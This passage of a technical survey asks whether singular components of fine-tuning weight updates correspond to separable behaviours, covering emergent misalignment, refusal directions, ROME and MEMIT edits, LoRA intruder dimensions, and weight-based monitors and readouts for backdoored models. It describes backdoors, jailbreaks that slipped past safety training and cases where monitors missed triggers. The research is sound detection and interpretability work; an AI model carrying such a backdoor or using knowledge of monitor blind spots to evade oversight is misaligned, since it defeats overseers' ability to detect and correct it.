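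One possible reason for the general model's lower loss is that a narrow model has to recognise medical questions before giving bad advice, and cross-entropy loss punishes rare confident mistakes heavily. Suppose the general model always gives the target word a probability of 0.5, for a loss of −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69. The narrow model gives the target word 0.55 in 98% of cases, but in the other 2% it fails to recognise the question as medical and gives the word only 0.0001. Its average loss is about 0.77, even though it does better in 98% of cases. It is unclear whether this happens in practice, since language models are usually very good at telling when a question is medical.

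Other training schedules did not lead to a narrow solution either. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with five learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. No run had both a lower training loss and clearly better general behaviour. However, all of these runs used LoRA, which can affect whether training favours the general solution.

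Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code and found broad misalignment in 10.4% of answers with rank-1 LoRA, 1.3% with rank-64 LoRA and about 0.3% with full fine-tuning. They suggest that a low-rank update lacks the capacity to build a dedicated mechanism for insecure code, so it strengthens a misaligned persona that the model already has. But full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced about 22% broad misalignment. The two smaller Qwen2.5 models trained on insecure code stayed at or below about 2% at every LoRA rank. The same data can therefore produce a narrow behaviour or a broad one, depending on the training method and the model.

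### One component, many named behaviours

A single rank-1 LoRA adapter gives ΔW exactly one singular component in one matrix. Soligo and colleagues used such an adapter, and so did Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) in *An Emergent Mirage*, when they trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice. In both cases the model became broadly misaligned, with that one component changing both the advice it had been trained to give and its answers to unrelated general questions. An auditor would probably list these as several behaviours, but no rank truncation could separate them.

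The adapter could also hold the narrow solution, so the number of components doesn't show how broad a behaviour is. An auditor who tested the component only on medical questions might label it "bad medical advice" in either case.

A component can also pick up unintended features of the data. When Rao and colleagues alternated between training a model on harmful and safe financial advice, part of what looked like learned safety evidently depended on answer length. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the model's misalignment, and further harmful training failed to bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again.

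They also failed to reproduce a reported sign that misalignment arrives as a distinct unit, namely a sudden turn in the direction of the LoRA weights. They saw one such turn at step 200, but it didn't coincide with the rise in misalignment or recur in later rounds of training.

### One named behaviour, many components

Full fine-tuning can spread broad misalignment across many components. Drake and Eberstadt truncated the update of their bad-medical model to its strongest components and increased the number kept, up to 256 per matrix. The misalignment rate rose gradually and levelled off near the full update's rate, while a model trained on good medical advice stayed near zero. Keeping more components also makes the update larger, which may explain some of the rise, and the experiment covers a single training run. Still, the result suggests that the number of components a behaviour occupies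 depends on how the model was trained, since LoRA can produce much the same behaviour with one component when it is limited to one.

Interventions on activations had similar results. Drake and Eberstadt took the average difference between the activations for misaligned and aligned answers, and removed that direction from the bad-medical model in a band of layers. Misalignment fell from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random direction had no effect. When they instead steered training away from the direction in a smaller model, misalignment rose from 24% to 50%. They think the optimiser overcompensated for the steering.

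In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned one layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct at a time on insecure code. For two of the four layers tested, training that layer alone was enough to cause strong misalignment. The researchers then averaged the shift that the update caused in the layer's activations and added this average vector to the original model's activations. This reproduced only part of the effect, and to match the fine-tuned model's misalignment they had to multiply the vector by 20 to 150, which made the answers less coherent. The result doesn't rule out that a single component of the update causes the misalignment, because the size of a component's output varies with the input, whereas the averaged vector is the same for every input.

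### Whether misaligned models share a mechanism

If training on medical, financial and sports advice always strengthened the same thing, "general misalignment" might naturally count as one behaviour. Soligo and colleagues report that different fine-tunes converge to the same linear representation. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared misalignment directions from models trained on different datasets and found that this holds only for some kinds of data. For the last two rows, they rewrote the advice or opinions as code without changing the content.

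| Base model | Training data compared | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | medical advice and odd aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | medical advice and odd aesthetic tastes as code | −0.12 |

The directions reflect the format of the data as well as its harmfulness. In the Olmo model trained on medical advice, removing the model's own direction lowered misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the insecure-code model's direction from the same medical-advice model raised misalignment to 15.3%, although the two directions were almost orthogonal.

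Even a high cosine can be misleading, because a language model's activations vary much more along some directions than others, and any two measured directions tend to share large components along the high-variance ones. Drake and Eberstadt corrected for this by whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. This reduced the cosine between their financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. After whitening, the six pairs of directions from four datasets had cosines of 0.03 to 0.27. Directions from repeated training runs on the same insecure code had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, so random variation between runs cannot explain the low values.

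In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for parts of the network that misaligned models share. They trained three LoRA versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on medical, financial and sports advice. For each of 368 attention heads, they inserted the fine-tuned head's output into the base model and measured how far the base model's activations moved towards misalignment. Three heads ranked in the top five by this measure in all three fine-tuned models.

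They then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the base model.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The shared heads were also partly interchangeable between models. On fixed answers, outputs of the three shared heads from another model restored on average between 59% and 119% of the effect of a model's own. The test used only nine prompts, but the effects are large enough to make a partly shared mechanism likely. The test does not locate that mechanism in ΔW. A head's output can change because earlier layers feed it different input, and Haseeb and Tahir note that their method does not isolate the parameter updates responsible. The three models could therefore use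 the same heads and still have quite different singular components.

### Refusal

Refusal looks like a much simpler behaviour, and earlier work suggested that one direction in the activations controls it. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* reports whole cones of such directions. If b₁ to b_N are orthogonal, the cone contains every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero

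and any direction in it can mediate refusal. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models supported cones of more dimensions, perhaps because their activations have more room for distinct directions.

Since orthogonal directions can still affect each other in later layers, the researchers proposed a stricter test. Two directions are representationally independent if removing either one leaves the other's cosine with the activations unchanged in every layer examined. They found several directions that approximately met this condition and still affected refusal, and intervening on several at once had a larger effect than intervening on one. Refusal therefore seems to involve more than one mechanism. But they found the directions by optimisation, so the results don't show that training stored refusal along them.

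The same caution applies to behaviours with different names. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), the cosine between a compliant persona's direction and the refusal direction was −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model. Yet the persona affected refusal more than such a small overlap could explain.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, unclear requests and tasks the model cannot do. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Strengthening any of the directions made the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests, but the wording differed. For example, one direction produced remarks about not being human, and another produced short expressions of confusion. Using sparse autoencoders,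 the researchers traced this pattern to a core of features shared by all 11 kinds, plus many specialised ones.

A small calculation shows what an SVD would do with such a structure. Suppose an update stores 11 kinds of refusal with equal strength, their inputs are orthogonal, and any two of their output directions have a cosine of 0.5. The squared singular values are then

6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, … (0.5 appears ten times)

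The top component responds equally to all 11 kinds, and its output direction is within 17° of their common core. Each of the other ten components strengthens some kinds and weakens others. These ten are equally strong, so the choice among them is arbitrary. None of the 11 named kinds has its own component, but the stable rank is 11/6 ≈ 1.83, in the range that prompted the auditing experiment.

### Units without names

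Someone who expects separable components could reply that the top component in this calculation does represent a single behaviour, refusal in general, and that we started with the wrong list of behaviours. This reply has some merit, because "general misalignment" was not an obvious category before 2025, and experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment. A model trained to have 52 biases could count as having 52 behaviours or one.

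Some units might not match any concept. Li and colleagues measured how far 822 prompts lay from the training examples in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the examples tended to produce more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. The model might therefore have learned to answer badly near these examples, with an effect that fades with distance. The correlation probably overstates how predictable single prompts are, because it uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and the best layer for each model. Zhang and colleagues predicted scores for individual prompts from activations before fine-tuning and explained 20–50% of the variation.

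As it stands, though, the reply cannot be proved wrong, because deleting any singular component changes something, and one can always call that change a unit. The claim becomes testable if researchers choose the components first, use one set of prompts to describe what each does, and then predict what deleting it will do on prompts of a different kind.

The predictions also need to beat those from an arbitrary way of dividing the same update. Take the k strongest components, rotate their input directions among themselves to get new orthogonal directions r₁ to r_k, and divide that part of the update into the pieces

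(ΔW·r₁)r₁ᵀ + (ΔW·r₂)r₂ᵀ + … + (ΔW·r_k)r_kᵀ

The rotated pieces add up to exactly the same matrix as the k singular components. If deleting a rotated piece has effects as coherent and predictable as those of deleting a singular component of similar size, the singular components are not special units. If deleting singular components has more coherent and predictable effects, and similar components appear when the same training runs again with a different random seed, they are good candidates for real units, even if no one has a name for them.

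## Edits restricted to rank one

Researchers sometimes restrict an update to one singular component per matrix, either by computing that component directly or by training LoRA with r = 1. If the edit changes one behaviour, a single component per matrix was evidently enough to change it. This does not show that ordinary fine-tuning, which has no such limit, would also have given the behaviour its own component.

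### Rewriting one fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), the best-known edit of this kind. ROME changes one fact by treating a feed-forward matrix W as an associative memory, which returns a stored output when given the matching input. Editing a model to place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle takes three steps.

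The first step is to find the key, the input that represents the subject. The editor runs the model on 50 short random texts that each end in "Space Needle" and averages the activations that enter W at the last token of the name to get the key, k.

The second step finds the value without changing any weights. Gradient descent searches for an output vector y that makes the model answer "Paris" when y replaces the layer's real output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so the model still treats the Space Needle as the same kind of thing.

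The third step adds an outer product to the matrix:

W′ = W + (y − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here C is the sum of xxᵀ over the inputs x that W receives on a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly y. For any other input x, the output changes by

(y − Wk) × (kᵀC⁻¹x) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The factor C⁻¹ turns the edit's input direction away from the directions ordinary inputs share. Suppose k = (1, 1) and C is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, so that the first coordinate is usually larger. An edit with input direction k would give the unrelated input (1, 0) half of the change meant for k. Using C⁻¹k = (0.25, 1) as the input direction reduces that share to a fifth.

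The update has one singular component, with input direction C⁻¹k and output direction y − Wk. Anyone with the weights from before and after the edit can therefore recover it by taking the SVD of their difference. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how the rank-one form can help identify the edited layer, and how the edited matrix can help identify the relation that changed, such as a landmark's location.

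One component does not always correspond to one fact, though. The key depends only on the subject, so the Space Needle's city and its height share a key, and W can return only one output for it. Changing both facts in the same layer therefore requires a y that encodes both, so the single component holds two facts. Conversely, ROME's edits work in only one direction, so changing the answer to "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" takes a second edit, although most people would call it the same fact.

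Meng and colleagues tested the method on false statements, 7,500 for GPT-2 XL and 2,000 for GPT-J, and compared it with ordinary fine-tuning of one layer on each statement. The table shows how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one, for the original prompt and for reworded prompts. It also shows how often the true answer still had the higher probability for similar subjects.

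| Model | Method | New answer | Reworded prompts | Similar subjects unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-J | No edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |

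ROME comes close to causal separation. An edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine made GPT-2 XL describe Curie as a physician, but did not change how it described the field of the physicist Robert Millikan.

Gradient descent on the same facts did much worse than ROME at leaving similar subjects alone. Limiting how far each weight could move protected them in GPT-J (78.6%), but then the new fact carried over to only 47.9% of reworded prompts. The comparison is somewhat unfair because fine-tuning used only the statement to be learned, whereas ROME also used C, a summary of other inputs. Still, it suggests that a ROME edit is precise because of how Meng and colleagues constructed it, and it gives no reason to expect the same precision from training.

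### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

A successful edit might still show where the model stores facts. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. They added noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer predicted the correct answer, then restored internal activations to their clean values to see which ones recovered it. Restoring the middle feed-forward layers at the last token of the name had a large effect, and edits there generalised best on average.

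Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing where a model stores a fact shows which layer to edit. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, traced each one, and applied ROME at nine different layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual place to edit GPT-J, edits worked slightly less well for facts with a stronger trace (a correlation of −0.13).

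Edits achieved over 96% of the possible improvement at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. An editor can therefore insert a fact almost anywhere. Hase and colleagues also found almost no relationship between tracing results and edit success when they judged edits by reworded prompts or by similar subjects. When they erased or strengthened known facts instead of replacing them, tracing still added at most about three percentage points to the explained variance. They suggest that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit in one layer can override what the others contribute.

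Rank-one edits also work in models other than transformers. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, applied ROME to Mamba, a language model with neither attention nor separate feed-forward layers. Each of its blocks has three projection matrices, and editing any one of them worked well over a range of early and middle layers. An edit can probably add an association to a matrix that many inputs pass through even if training would not have stored one there, since Mamba is unlikely to store each fact separately in all of these places.

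### Many edits to the same matrices

Edits that are nearly harmless one at a time can ruin a model when they accumulate. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B in 20 rounds of 100. MEMIT is a successor to ROME that inserts many facts at once and spreads them over several layers. The model's general language abilities and the success of the edits held up at first, fell quickly after round 10, and had almost vanished by round 20.

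Their explanation concerns the singular components of the full weight matrix W. They first added random disturbances of equal size to different parts of its spectrum. Disturbing the strongest components did a lot of damage, while disturbing the weakest did little. However, the groups of strong components contained fewer directions, so the same disturbance was also more concentrated there. Over the 20 rounds, the leading singular vectors gradually turned until they were nearly orthogonal to their original directions.

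The similarity between the old and new leading parts of W dropped sharply only after about round 15, when the model was already failing, so the drop may not have caused the failure. An intervention by Zhang and colleagues gives better evidence. They expressed each update in terms of W's own singular vectors and deleted every part that read from or wrote to a leading direction. With this filter, MEMIT still inserted facts with 83% success in a test of 10,000 edits, whereas it degraded rapidly without the filter. The filter also makes each update smaller, which could account for some of the improvement.

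An auditor who sees one rank-one edit leave everything else intact can't assume that a sum of such edits will do the same. Each edit may disturb the model too little to measure, yet 2,000 of them together can destroy abilities that no single edit targeted.

### A rank-one adapter for reasoning

In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) studied a much larger behaviour than recalling a single fact. They trained Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA at r = 1.

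| Benchmark | Before training | Rank-one LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH-500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap on it is three problems. The rank-one adapter had less than 0.03% as many trainable parameters as the model.

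However, the adapter has 448 components, one for each of seven matrices in each of 64 layers. When Ward and colleagues removed all the feed-forward components and kept the attention components, the model did worse on one of the three benchmarks than it had before training. The attention components had evidently adapted to work with the feed-forward ones and did not hold an independent share of the skill.

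A rank-one component is easy to monitor because at each token it multiplies its output direction by a single number. Ward and colleagues collected the passages where each component's number was largest and had a language model describe what they had in common. One component responded to the word "Wait", another to single-letter variables in mathematics, and a third to position numbers in the names of molecules. But the language model judged only 22% of the components to have one clear meaning, about the same proportion as for ordinary neurons in the base model.

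They then trained a sparse autoencoder on all 448 numbers together. It found roughly 2,000 features, with at most 16 active at a time on average, and the language model judged 62% of them to have one clear meaning. One responded to hesitation such as "Hmm", and another to "is" where it states an equality in a definition. Sparse features may be easier to describe regardless of what they represent, so an untrained autoencoder would have been a useful control. Still, the result is what one would expect if restricting each matrix to one component left meaningful units spread over several matrices, with each component taking part in many of them.

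The descriptions also cover only what activates a component. Ward and colleagues tried to steer the model along the component directions, but the results were inconclusive. Steering had noticeable effects only at more than 50 times the normal activation, and at that strength the model tended to write "Wait" and backtrack.

### LoRA as one added vector

An adapter with many components available may use only one output direction. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found this when they trained Gemma 3 12B on tasks where the model has to draw a conclusion that no single example states. In one task, the model learns the distances between "City 12345" and other cities, and must then name the city. In another, it learns to choose risky or safe options, and must then describe its attitude to risk. In a third, it learns the outputs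 of an unnamed function, and must then describe the function.

They applied a rank-64 LoRA adapter to one matrix in one layer and recorded the vector ΔW·x that it added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost all of the 780 pairs of vectors had a cosine close to 1 or −1, so the adapter was adding much the same direction, up to sign, whatever the text was about.

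ΔW may still have had more than one strong component. For example, the two-by-two identity matrix has two equally strong components, but it maps the inputs (10, 1) and (10, −1) to outputs with a cosine of 0.98, because the inputs themselves are nearly parallel. Activations often share a large part, so a component that responds to the differences between them could be strong and still hardly show up in this test.

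A more direct test replaced the adapter with a fixed vector. The average of the vectors the adapter added reproduced part of the effect on the function task. Vectors trained from scratch did at least as well as LoRA on every task except one.

The exception was a backdoor task, in which the model should take risks only when the prompt contains a trigger. Wang and colleagues left this task out of their cosine comparison. LoRA and a trained vector both taught the model the backdoor, with nearly perfect accuracy on new examples of the trained kind, but neither taught it to report that it had one. The vector's success is surprising because the vector is the same with and without the trigger. It probably changes what the last token attends to, so that the token picks up the trigger if there is one. When the researchers restored the original attention queries in all layers, the trigger stopped working.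 A single direction can therefore produce opposite behaviours depending on the prompt.

The direction was also not unique. Wang and colleagues trained vectors for the same function in five separate runs, and the vectors had low cosine similarity with one another. If many different directions can each produce a behaviour, finding one of them does not show where the behaviour is stored.

LoRA on a single layer taught the model to describe the function, whereas LoRA on all layers almost completely failed to do so, probably because it overfitted the training examples.

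### Intruder dimensions

LoRA's restriction is often visible in the fine-tuned weights. Shuttleworth and colleagues call the strong new singular vectors that LoRA creates *intruder dimensions*. A singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder if its cosine with every singular vector of the original matrix is below some threshold, such as 0.5. A vector can meet this condition even if the original vectors span the whole space, because it can be a mixture of thousands of them without being close to any one. In Llama 2 7B, they found intruders among the ten strongest singular vectors for LoRA ranks up to at least 256. At rank 2,048, the model trained on mathematics had none and closely resembled a fully fine-tuned model.

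Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, attribute the difference to how concentrated the update is. A new component appears as an intruder only if it is strong enough to stand out from the matrix's existing singular values, and they calculate the required strength for each matrix from its original spectrum. For a square matrix of pure noise, their formula gives a threshold of half the largest singular value, or about 32τ for a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with entries of typical size τ. An update with a norm of 60τ passes this threshold if it consists of two equal components, each with a strength of 42τ. If the same update is spread evenly over 1,000 components, each has a strength of only 1.9τ.

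On 18 LoRA adapters, the formula predicted the threshold within a factor of two for 82% of the matrices. This is weak evidence, since giving every matrix its adapter's median threshold did equally well (83%). The formula was more useful for telling which matrices had intruders, ranking a matrix with intruders above one without them about 89% of the time. Updates from full fine-tuning were far below the threshold in every layer.

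To test whether intruders hold what a model has just learned, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the strongest one in each matrix. In a Llama 2 7B model trained on mathematics, reducing these intruders to 30% of their strength lowered accuracy on the task by only 0.1% and undid a third of the damage fine-tuning had done to the model's general language modelling. Weakening original components of similar strength made that damage worse. Most of these intruders' strength was therefore unnecessary for the new task, though the remaining 30% may have been essential.

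### What unrestricted training chooses

All of these edits show that one direction per matrix can be enough for a behaviour. To infer that ordinary training stores the behaviour in the same way, one would have to find the restricted solution inside an unrestricted update. Drake and Eberstadt looked for it in Qwen2.5-32B models trained on insecure code, where rank-one LoRA had caused broad misalignment and full fine-tuning had not. They measured the cosine between the change in the model's activations and a direction for misaligned answers:

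| Update | Cosine with the misaligned direction |
|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | +0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | +0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | +0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | −0.10 |
| Full fine-tuning, truncated to rank one | −0.12 |

When the full fine-tuning update was truncated, the cosine was negative however many components were kept. If full fine-tuning had learned the same thing as rank-one LoRA and then covered it with weaker components, truncation should have uncovered it. The truncated updates were measured on a different set of prompts, on which the full update scored −0.08. The misalignment also did not appear briefly and then fade, since it never exceeded 0.75% at any checkpoint during full fine-tuning. The misaligned direction came from LoRA models, so the measurement could miss a form of misalignment specific to full fine-tuning, but the question here is whether the LoRA solution was present.

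For reasoning, the comparison is less direct but supports the same conclusion. Ward and colleagues used one component per matrix and recovered most of the gain from imitating DeepSeek R1. Cai and colleagues took similar but unrestricted updates, kept only the top component and enlarged it, which left almost no accuracy. The enlargement probably did some of the damage, but even when a good rank-one solution exists, training is evidently not guaranteed to put it in the top component.

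Edits restricted to rank one are even weaker evidence about whether training keeps two behaviours apart, because they allow only one component per matrix. A model that learns a quirk and its concealment under this restriction must either use the same component for both or use different matrices.

Shuttleworth and colleagues came closest to testing several behaviours when they trained RoBERTa on six tasks in succession, merging each LoRA update into the weights before starting the next. Each task added its own intruder dimensions. This may not show that the tasks were stored separately, because each task also started from a fresh random adapter, which would encourage new directions whatever the task was. The new directions did not protect earlier tasks, on which performance fell faster than under full fine-tuning. It fell most at the lowest LoRA ranks, which had created the most intruder dimensions.

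## Reading behaviours from the top singular vectors

The top singular components of a weight update ΔW may reflect what the model learned in training, even when the update's rank is unconstrained. Researchers have looked for evidence of this by checking which inputs activate the unmodified top singular vectors, or which words those vectors make the model more likely to write.

### Safety training and the strongest input directions

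Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, trained small language models on an artificial language in which each input names an operation and something to apply it to. Some combinations count as unsafe, just as "design a bomb" is unsafe but "design a bicycle" and "give the history of bombs" are safe. Safety training taught the models to answer unsafe combinations with a fixed null token, which represents refusal, and to keep carrying out the safe ones.

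They then took ΔW for a feed-forward matrix near the end of the network and computed, for each of the 15 strongest components,

σᵢ × (vᵢᵀa)

Here a is the activation entering the matrix just before the model starts its answer, scaled to length one. The result is how much the component adds to the output. Unsafe inputs gave large values along a few of the top components, while safe inputs gave values close to zero.

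The largest changes lie along the top components partly because of how this measure is defined, since σᵢ is largest there. But the definition does not account for the contrast between safe and unsafe inputs, because the SVD uses no information about which inputs are unsafe.

Jain and colleagues also constructed jailbreaks, which are unsafe inputs designed to get past the refusal. One kind succeeded 97% of the time against one of the models. Successful jailbreaks activated the top components about as little as safe inputs did. The components therefore track which requests the model treats as unsafe, so an auditor who labelled them "unsafe requests" would be wrong about the jailbreaks.

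Safety training taught these models only one new behaviour, so the experiment couldn't show two behaviours in different components. Some of the findings also held in Llama models, but the Llama versions compared differ in general instruction training as well as safety training.

### Monitoring with output directions

Zhong and Raghunathan based their monitor on this result. In each layer they use the two matrices that write into the main stream of activations, which are the last matrix of the attention block and the last matrix of the feed-forward block. From each ΔW they take the 20 strongest output directions u. While the model handles ordinary conversations, the monitor records the lowest and highest cosine between each u and the activation at any token. It flags a new conversation if, for any u and any token t,

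cos(hₜ, u) < lowest − 0.01 or cos(hₜ, u) > highest + 0.01

where hₜ is the activation after that layer.

Even with this many directions, false alarms should become rarer as the monitor sees more conversations. If all conversations come from the same source, the nth one sets a new record on a given direction with probability at most 2/n, so the chance that it causes a false alarm on any of m directions is at most 2m/n. In a 32-layer model, m is 1,160, because the monitor skips the last three layers. After 45,000 conversations, the bound is about 5%. The measured rates for the backdoored models were below 1%, presumably because the same few odd conversations set records on many directions at once, and because of the margin of 0.01.

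The tests covered nine kinds of backdoored model, all trained to comply with dangerous requests when a trigger is present. The monitor flagged 93–100% of triggered conversations in eight of them and 67% in the ninth, a LoRA model. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that this model's trigger words were too common in the ordinary conversations. A repeat with rare trigger words raised the figure only to 70%, but the model in that repeat also wrote partly incoherent text.

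The monitor was also tested on three models whose makers had tried to remove a subject from them. It flagged 91% of conversations about Harry Potter in one model and 95% of those about harmful content in another, but only 36% of those about hazardous biology and hacking in the third. The false alarm rate stayed under 2%.

Zhong and Raghunathan gave one backdoored model 313 harmful prompts and 313 harmless ones with similar wording, and compared its activations with and without the trigger. One direction cleanly separated the triggered prompts from the rest, whether or not the request was harmful. Principal component analysis of the activations could also do this, but it needed hundreds of triggered examples and failed with ten.

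That direction ranked twelfth in its matrix, so an auditor who truncated the matrix's update to rank one would have discarded it. The truncated model might still have had the backdoor, because other matrices may also have held a usable signal. But the case shows that the component most useful for recognising a behaviour can rank well below the first.

Subtracting the base model's weights matters for this method. When the researchers skipped that step and applied the method to the fine-tuned matrices, it detected every triggered prompt in some models but did little better than chance in others.

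### Turning singular vectors into words

A monitor can only flag a behaviour that occurs in the conversations it watches. In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues tested a way to read the same output directions without conversations. Their token readout turns a direction into a ranked list of the tokens in the model's vocabulary. The simplest version treats u as an activation at the end of the network and applies the model's final steps to it to score every token.

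This ignores what the later layers do to u on the way. A better version first multiplies u by a matrix J, which estimates how a small change at that layer alters the final layer, averaged over ordinary text:

scores = W_out · norm(J·u)

Here W_out is the model's output matrix and "norm" is its final rescaling. The version that worked best, the J++-lens, estimates J with less noise.

Petrowitsch and colleagues took the top four singular vectors from each of the two writing matrices in a layer. Because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, they read each one in both directions, which gives 16 ranked token lists per layer. Each layer adds 1/(60 + r) to a token's score, where r is the token's best rank in that layer's lists. The total scores over layers 8 to 31 give one final ranking of 72,558 tokens.

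All the backdoored models are fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-4B. The table shows the rank of the highest-ranked target word, such as "hate" or "whale". The last column comes from a method that ignores the weights and ranks tokens by how often fine-tuning raised their scores on ordinary text.

| What the backdoor does | Simple readout of ΔW | J++ readout of ΔW | J++ readout, control model | Comparing outputs |
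|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a hateful sentence | 3 | 2 | 2,118 | 2 |
| Brings up whales after a trigger string | 28 | 1 | 2,099 | 1 |
| Brings up whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 4 | 730 | 1 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | 31 | 20 | 3,143 | 116 |
| Complies with harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | 11 | 7 | 44 | 895 |
| Complies with harmful requests (LoRA) | 14 | 1 | 2 | 16,100 |

Each backdoor also had a second version meant to be harder to find, making 12 settings. The J++ readout put a target word among the first ten in 11 of them, and the simple readout did so in two. Both readouts used the same singular vectors, so a vector that yields only gibberish may be meaningful but badly decoded.

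Comparing the two models' activations on ordinary text put a target word in the top ten for only one of the six backdoors in the table. No method found everything. Methods that compare weights can also fail when a model is changed in ways that leave its behaviour intact, such as reordering its hidden units.

The strongest direction in each layer often points to the behaviour, but weaker ones can add to the evidence. With only the strongest direction in each layer, the J++ readout placed a target word in the first ten for four of the six backdoors. But the word for the whale backdoor with a trigger string fell from 1st to 18th, and the word for the Musk backdoor fell from 20th to 63rd. Reading both signs was essential in one case, where the simple readout with one direction per layer ranked "hate" 7th using both signs and 11,716th using one.

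This is not yet blind recovery, because the researchers chose the target words by comparing what the backdoored and control models wrote when the trigger was present, which an auditor cannot do. The backdoor examples also made up 20–50% of each model's training data. Behaviour trained on that much data should strongly affect the update, so the high rankings don't show where a behaviour trained on a much smaller share would rank.

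### What the control models revealed

For every backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. Anything a method finds in both models reflects the training data rather than the backdoor.

This showed that two apparent successes were false. The first concerns the models that comply with harmful requests. Since no single word names that behaviour, the target was a set of refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal". The readout ranked one of these words first in the LoRA model, but it also ranked one second in the control, which always refuses. It had detected that fine-tuning changed something about refusal, but did not distinguish a model with a backdoor from one without. With full fine-tuning, the corresponding ranks were 7 and 44, at best a small difference.

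The second involved a search for the trigger. Here the researchers used the matrices that read from the main stream, took their strongest input directions v, and measured how well the activation for each token in the vocabulary matched them. A trigger word came first or second in four of the six models. In the controls for those four, it came between first and third. Fine-tuning had taught the controls to respond to the trigger because it was in the prompts, even though their answers did not depend on it. (In the other two models, "hate" and "whale" came first in place of the trigger.)

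Monitoring may partly work for the same reason. Zhong and Raghunathan saved their fully fine-tuned models every 100 steps and report that the backdoors matured at around step 250. For two of the three trigger types, the monitor already flagged every triggered prompt at step 100, in all six models. The directions apparently began responding to the trigger before it reliably changed the model's answers. This is useful for monitoring, but it means that a direction can indicate a behaviour without producing it.

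### One subject, many singular vectors

Some image models allow a more direct reading because they represent pictures and text in the same space. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one such model, CLIP, separately on flowers, pets and birds. For each attention head in the last four layers, they multiplied the value and output matrices and took the SVD of the change in the product. They then described each output direction as a mixture of a few phrases, such as "alpine flowers" or "english bulldog", and asked a language model whether the phrases suited the fine-tuning subject.

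Most of the update's singular vectors matched the new subject, for all three subjects and under both full fine-tuning and LoRA. The singular vectors of the full weights hardly changed, so the update added content about the new subject while preserving the large majority of what those weights encode.

The descriptions may be tidier than the vectors. The method picks each further phrase partly because it resembles the phrases already chosen:

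score = match with the unexplained part + λ × average similarity to the chosen phrases

A positive λ therefore favours sets with a single theme. It would also help to know how many of the original model's vectors the judge would have linked to flowers.

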